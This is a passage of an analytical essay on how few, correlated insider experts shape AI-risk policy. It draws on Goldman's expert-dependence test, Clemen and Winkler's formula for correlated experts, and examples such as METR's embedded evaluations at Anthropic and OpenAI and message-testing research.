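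## Where does the pattern break down when a field has few insiders?

If House Democrats create their select committee, it will have few witnesses to choose from. The obvious candidates are people Congress has already heard from, such as Bengio and Kokotajlo. Lazarsfeld based his model on opinion leaders who lived all over Erie County and passed on speeches they had not written. The model would not have fit a county with only five opinion leaders who all knew each other and wrote the speeches themselves.

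### Authors who vouch for their own ideas

The two-step flow gives ideas a crude quality check. As Katz pointed out, an opinion leader selects what to pass on, so a neighbour who finds a speech unconvincing can choose not to repeat it. The check disappears when an idea's author is also the person vouching for it. When Kokotajlo told senators how soon AI companies might automate their own research, he was giving his own estimate. His time at OpenAI made him more credible, but the senators had no intermediary who had examined the estimate and decided it was worth repeating.

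Bostrom's *Superintelligence* has a similar problem. Bostrom used surveys of experts to argue that human-level AI was likely by mid-century. Fisher and Severini point out that about 68 percent of the respondents came from conferences that Bostrom and the surveys' other creators had organised. He and his co-author acknowledged that people who answer such a survey may already take the subject unusually seriously. But a reader of the book could easily have thought that the whole field had confirmed Bostrom's expectations.

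Advocates can reply that other experts have since come to agree with the original authors. How much this adds depends on why they agree. The philosopher Alvin Goldman worked through the question in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001). Suppose a senator knows that one expert, X, believes a claim, and then learns that a second expert, Y, believes it too. She should multiply the odds that the claim is true by this ratio:

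chance that Y agrees with X if the claim is true ÷ chance that Y agrees with X if the claim is false

If Y is a disciple who repeats whatever X says, he will agree whether X is right or wrong, so his agreement adds no evidence. The same is true if Y follows X only 80 percent of the time, as long as he is equally likely to do so when X is wrong. His agreement is informative only if he is less likely to agree when X is wrong. If he would agree 80 percent of the time when X is right and 40 percent when X is wrong, his agreement doubles the odds that X is right.

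Y can pass this test without having thought of the argument himself, by listening to X's reasons, looking for objections X never considered, and finding that those objections fail. Hinton and Bengio probably do fairly well on it. They had thought Legg's forecast was crazy and changed their minds years later, so they can't have been following him blindly.

Someone who only repeats another person's opinion may still add evidence for it. Coady argues in *When experts disagree* that Goldman's principle, which denies this, is not true in general. One reason to doubt the principle, given by Mercier and Morin (2019) in *Majority rules*, is that someone who repeats a friend's opinion may have independent grounds for trusting that friend. A computer scientist who takes the AI risk argument entirely from Bostrom has at least judged him worth listening to, and many of her colleagues have not.

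### How much is a hundred signatures worth?

Most experts are somewhere between disciples and fully independent judges. *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) gives a formula showing that a group of experts who tend to make the same mistakes is worth only as much as a smaller group of independent ones.

Suppose that *n* experts each estimate the year in which AI will be able to do most jobs. They are all equally accurate, and the correlation between any two experts' errors is *r*. If the errors are unrelated, averaging the estimates divides the variance of the error by *n*, because one expert's mistakes tend to cancel out another's. If the errors are correlated, everyone shares part of the mistake, and averaging can't remove that part. The variance of the average is then (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n* times that of a single expert. An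 average of *k* independent experts would have 1/*k* times the variance of a single expert. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent experts:

*k* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

| Correlation between errors | 10 experts count as | 100 experts count as | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | none |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

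When the correlation between experts' errors is 0.5, ten experts count for about 1.8 independent experts and a hundred count for about 2. At a correlation of *r*, no number of experts can count for more than 1/*r* independent ones, and Clemen and Winkler called such limits "remarkably low". Going from ten experts to a hundred adds less than 0.2, while adding one equally accurate outsider whose errors are unrelated to theirs would add 1.

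The figure of 0.5 is an assumption, and nobody seems to have measured the real one for AI risk. *Why Are Experts Correlated?* (Broomell and Budescu, 2009) cites studies that found correlations of 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine and 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling. Those figures can't go straight into the formula because they measure how closely experts' estimates agree, and good experts agree partly because they are right.

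In AI safety, however, experts' views may well be fairly highly correlated. According to Broomell and Budescu, experts resemble each other because they see the same data, have similar training and discuss their views together. All three apply to the AI safety community, which critics already accuse of insularity.

A long list of signatories can therefore mislead a politician who takes each name for a separate judgement, and experiments suggest that she probably will take them that way. Mercier and Morin describe studies in which participants ignored the correlation between forecasters' errors, even when researchers told them it was strong. People did give less weight to agreement when they saw a specific cause for it. In one experiment, participants played an executive whose colleagues all recommended the same purchase, and were less impressed if a boss had ordered the colleagues to recommend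 it. But a list of names and job titles doesn't show who persuaded whom.

Whether the list misleads readers also depends on what they want to learn from it. García Martínez mainly wanted British parliamentarians to see that serious people worry about extinction. A hundred signatures show that directly, even though the signatories got the idea from each other. The same signatures are much weaker evidence that extinction is likely. They would be stronger evidence if the signatories had reached their view in different ways, such as by testing AI agents themselves, as Dawn Song's team did, or by studying how institutions lose control of technology.

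There are two further reasons not to dismiss such lists. Mercier and Morin report that people tend to give majorities too little weight compared with their own opinions, so a politician who counts every name as a separate opinion may be offsetting that tendency. The formula also applies to sceptics. The AI researchers who dismissed Bostrom in 2015 had also studied similar things and talked to each other, so their large number was weaker evidence than it looked.

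In *Wisdom or Madness*, Cooke (2025) compared experts' judgements with what later happened and found that agreement among experts did not predict how well a panel performed. This finding is mildly encouraging for the International AI Safety Report, whose contributors disagree about loss of control.

### Equity, employers and silence

Goldman thinks a layperson choosing between two experts should prefer the one without a stake in the answer, if other evidence doesn't settle the matter. He cites a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs. In it, 38 percent of studies sponsored by nonprofits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 percent of those sponsored by drug companies. A gap like that could arise without anyone lying, for example if companies only pay for trials they expect to go well.

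A drug company wants a favourable result, but it is less clear what an AI company wants people to believe. Employees with shares might play down a danger that could lead to regulation, or exaggerate it because investors could be attracted to a product that seems powerful enough to end the world. The investor Marc Andreessen, whom Fisher and Severini quote, accuses some chief executives of wanting rules that would protect them from start-ups and openly available models.

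The hype theory explains some things better than others. Yudkowsky was writing about the danger years before DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic existed, so the argument can't have begun as their marketing. Most of the large companies also asked Newsom to veto SB 1047, which is odd if they wanted strict rules to keep out competitors. In September 2026, OpenAI supported a Senate bill that safety groups distrusted, which fits Andreessen's theory better. Andreessen also has a stake in this because he invests in AI companies.

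A warning is more credible when it costs the speaker money. People might give a free warning whether or not they believe it, but those who don't believe it have much less reason to give it if it costs them a fortune. The audience therefore learns more about what the speaker thinks from a costly warning. Hinton's resignation and Coxon's forfeited equity both made them more credible in this way.

A sacrifice is evidence that someone is sincere, not that they are right. People have given up far more than stock options for false beliefs. The speaker may also get something in return, such as fame or a new career. And audiences who believe only people who have resigned will ignore those with the most recent information. Hubinger and Marks still worked at Anthropic when they supported Coxon, so they knew more about its current models than anyone who had left, but they also had to consider their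 employer.

Secrecy agreements cause a different problem by affecting which warnings the public hears at all. In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused. OpenAI said it had never taken back anyone's shares, and after the report it released most former staff from the promise.

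Before then, a senator who noticed that few former employees were complaining might have concluded that they had little to complain about. In a large profession, other people could have described the same problems, but when only a few hundred people have seen a model before its release, one contract can silence many of the people who know about it.

According to Transformer, Richard Ngo, a former DeepMind and OpenAI researcher, said in a survey that outsiders can't easily tell how far to trust safety advocates' stated motives, especially when acting on them tends to have "the same outcomes as deliberate power-seeking". For example, a founder will raise billions of dollars and hire the best researchers whether he builds AI because he fears it or because he wants power.

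### When the experts split

Politicians often defer to experts on technical subjects. Fisher and Severini describe two apparently good reasons to do so with AI: regulation won't work without the cooperation of companies and scientists, and most politicians and voters don't understand the technology well enough to judge for themselves. But the "AI expert community" they defer to is an overlapping group of computer scientists, technology executives and think-tank researchers who disagree with each other, so Newsom couldn't decide whether to sign SB 1047 just by deferring to experts.

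Goldman lists five things a layperson can look at when experts disagree: their arguments, how many others agree with them, their credentials, their interests and their track records. These may not help much in choosing between Hinton and LeCun. They shared a Turing Award, so their credentials don't separate them. Counting supporters is unreliable because the supporters' views are correlated on both sides. When SB 1047 was being debated, LeCun worked for a company that would have had to comply with it and Hinton no longer did, so comparing their interests slightly favours Hinton.

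Arguments between experts can help a senator judge whom to trust, even though she can't check most of their technical claims. If one expert keeps answering the other's objections and gets no answers to his own, Goldman thinks that is reasonable evidence of expertise, though he warns against mistaking a quick, polished speaker for a knowledgeable one. The senator has little chance to see such exchanges in closed meetings or in briefings where everyone is on the same side.

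Track records would be better, but nobody can have one for predicting human extinction. Forecasts about technology can be checked. Fisher and Severini give the example of Theodore Modis, a critic of the idea that technological progress will keep accelerating, who once expected internet use to level off at around 72 percent. It had reached about 92 percent in the United States by the time they wrote. That error is a reason to be wary of his method, but someone good at predicting what AI will be able to do may still be bad at predicting whether people will control it.

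Fisher and Severini argue that much of the disagreement depends on nontechnical questions: whether a machine can be intelligent, how far ahead anyone can usefully predict technology, and whether innovation will speed up or slow down. They want governments to consult philosophers and political theorists as well as AI researchers. That would bring in people who are less likely to share the AI community's errors. But Fisher and Severini admit that academics in these fields have often dismissed such questions, so many would have to catch up first.

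Part of the disagreement has also since become more technical. In early 2025, sceptics could point to research suggesting that research productivity halves about every 13 years. By autumn 2026, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) could directly study how much AI was speeding up research at a frontier company. Insiders have a much better claim to deference on a question like this because they have the data, but hardly anyone without that data can tell when they are wrong.

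### What gets lost in retelling

Anthropic's public account of this acceleration was more definite than its private one. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares two versions of the company's August 2026 risk report. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor ...". In the private version, which METR read, the central estimate was just under 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated that one of the company's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

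Anthropic had all the numbers and still left the uncertainty out of its summary. A senator who hears about the report from an aide who read a newspaper article about it will probably miss even more. She might notice disagreement among hundreds of independent sources, but when there are only a few, she can hear the same simplified version from several people and take it as confirmation.

Speakers sometimes drop a condition deliberately, because it makes their message less likely to get attention. In March 2026, protesters outside Anthropic's office wanted chief executives to commit to pausing AI development if everyone else did too. That condition matters because a company that pauses alone may fall behind. But Transformer thinks such hedged demands can rally only so many people, and the protest drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred.

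Relying on messengers from outside the field also carries risks. The Center for AI Safety hired John Sherman, a former television producer, to run its public engagement. It parted ways with him a little over two weeks later, after clips surfaced in which he told podcast listeners that the "proper reaction" to the AI race was to go to the companies' labs and "burn them down". Sherman said he regretted the wording and had meant that people would reasonably want to shut AI down. A messenger can add a recommendation, such as arson, that isn't part of the researchers' argument, and his employer then has to explain that it disagrees.

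People can also judge a message by its messenger's politics. At a public event with Sanders, Hinton illustrated the danger of a persuasive AI by saying that someone who wanted to invade the Capitol would only need to talk people into it. Sanders paused, said "Okay" and changed the subject. Many Republicans would have taken Hinton's example as a remark about Donald Trump. This would hardly matter if a thousand scientists were equally well known for warning about AI, but Hinton is the person advocates cite most.

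Effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has funded much of AI safety, has put off both Silicon Valley and the left in Washington. A former Biden official quoted in Transformer said that people in Silicon Valley see effective altruists as just to the right of Elizabeth Warren, while the left in Washington thinks they are "the devil".

This problem may be less serious than it sounds. Sanders's early support for a ban on superintelligence did not stop Cruz from calling the risk scary or Hawley from investigating OpenAI. Legislators may ignore an unwelcome ally as long as someone from their own side also raises the concern.

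### Assessors inside the companies

One remedy is to let outsiders see what insiders see. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR was getting access similar to an employee's. Six METR staff now work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic reasons that it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help criminals or competitors, but that assessors can examine this information and tell the public what they conclude. It also thinks assessors should not own shares in the company they assess.

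In November, OpenAI announced similar agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The four organizations can publish independently within an agreed scope, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

The early results from Anthropic suggest that METR does not just repeat what the company tells it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. By Goldman's test, METR's disagreement on the threshold makes its agreement on the risks more informative.

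But readers still have to take much of this on trust. Anthropic let METR share its main conclusions but redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". METR could at least disclose that there were redactions and describe the important ones. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could speed up other AI developers, which is a legitimate safety reason but also suits its commercial interests. Researchers at both organizations were quite uncertain how to interpret the evidence, so a reader who could see it might have reached a different conclusion.

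The other limitation is that assessors come from the same small pool. METR works inside both companies and has long-standing ties to the industry, so any blind spot it has will probably affect its assessments of both. OpenAI's use of four organisations helps somewhat, though they may share blind spots. An assessor with this much access is also an insider, with secrets to keep and a relationship to protect. The arrangement usefully adds a few insiders who hold no shares, but it doesn't let outsiders check their work.

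Irene Solaiman, the head of policy at Hugging Face, has said that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. Her company is in early discussions with Anthropic about becoming an evaluator, so she isn't disinterested. Repeatable tests are particularly helpful here because a second team with different training and a different funder can rerun them, whereas nobody can repeat a judgement that rests on redacted documents.

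### Messengers from outside the field

Other advocates want to stop relying on researchers as messengers. In Transformer's article, Sherman calls for "an army of surrogates who are regular people" to talk about AI in their own communities. These surrogates would resemble the original opinion leaders much more than a Nobel laureate does. Akshyae Singh, who co-founded an accelerator for AI safety content creators, has started an eight-week programme for people who make videos on YouTube, TikTok and Instagram.

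Most supporters of this approach also want to talk about something else, at least at first. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested which messages about AI would make Americans most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. In October 2025 they showed 1,063 people sets of four messages, drawn at random from a list of 18, and asked them to pick the most and least compelling. Each person did this 15 times. The messages covered jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk.

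Jobs did best, and children also did well. Existential risk came last overall and did poorly in nearly every group, though it came fourth among people aged 18 to 24. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people avoid reminders of death and find it hard to relate to a danger nobody has experienced. Real cases get more attention. Trippenbach and colleagues report that searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until August 2025, when news outlets covered suicides linked to chatbots.

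The experiment measured only what people said would move them, not what they did. It also made them rank the messages, so someone alarmed by all six themes still had to put one last. Even the result for jobs is less useful than it looks, because people in focus groups rarely connected worries about their own jobs with politics and often thought retraining was up to them. The experiment also took place before the attack on Hugging Face, which made loss of control much less abstract.

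Trippenbach and colleagues cite Lazarsfeld and Katz on the influence of people in one's own community, but their experiment varied only the message, not who delivered it. It therefore doesn't test whether a nurse or a pastor would persuade more people than a professor. The study of social media creators in 2024 is better evidence on that question, though it wasn't about AI. Researchers could easily test this directly by showing people the same short video about AI and telling different viewers that the speaker is an AI researcher, a teacher or a local business owner.

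Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy, objects to building a popular movement at all. He told Transformer that such a movement might end up dropping existential risk, because demands that draw crowds, such as a halt to data centres, don't necessarily make good policy. He also thinks a badly run movement could waste safety advocates' two best assets, their experts' credibility and the public's vague support for regulation. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First answers that Congress will pass a law on AI anyway, and that organised groups will decide what it contains.

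Events in September 2026 gave some support to both McCoy and Leicht. Anger about data centres probably helped get politicians talking about AI, as McCoy would expect, but Speaker Johnson's narrow data centre bill is roughly what Leicht feared.

New messengers also can't fully replace the insiders. A teacher who learned about loss of control from a video may reach people who would never listen to Hinton, but she adds no new evidence that he is right. If her congresswoman asks how likely a catastrophe is, or what a law should require, the teacher will have to point her to the same few researchers.
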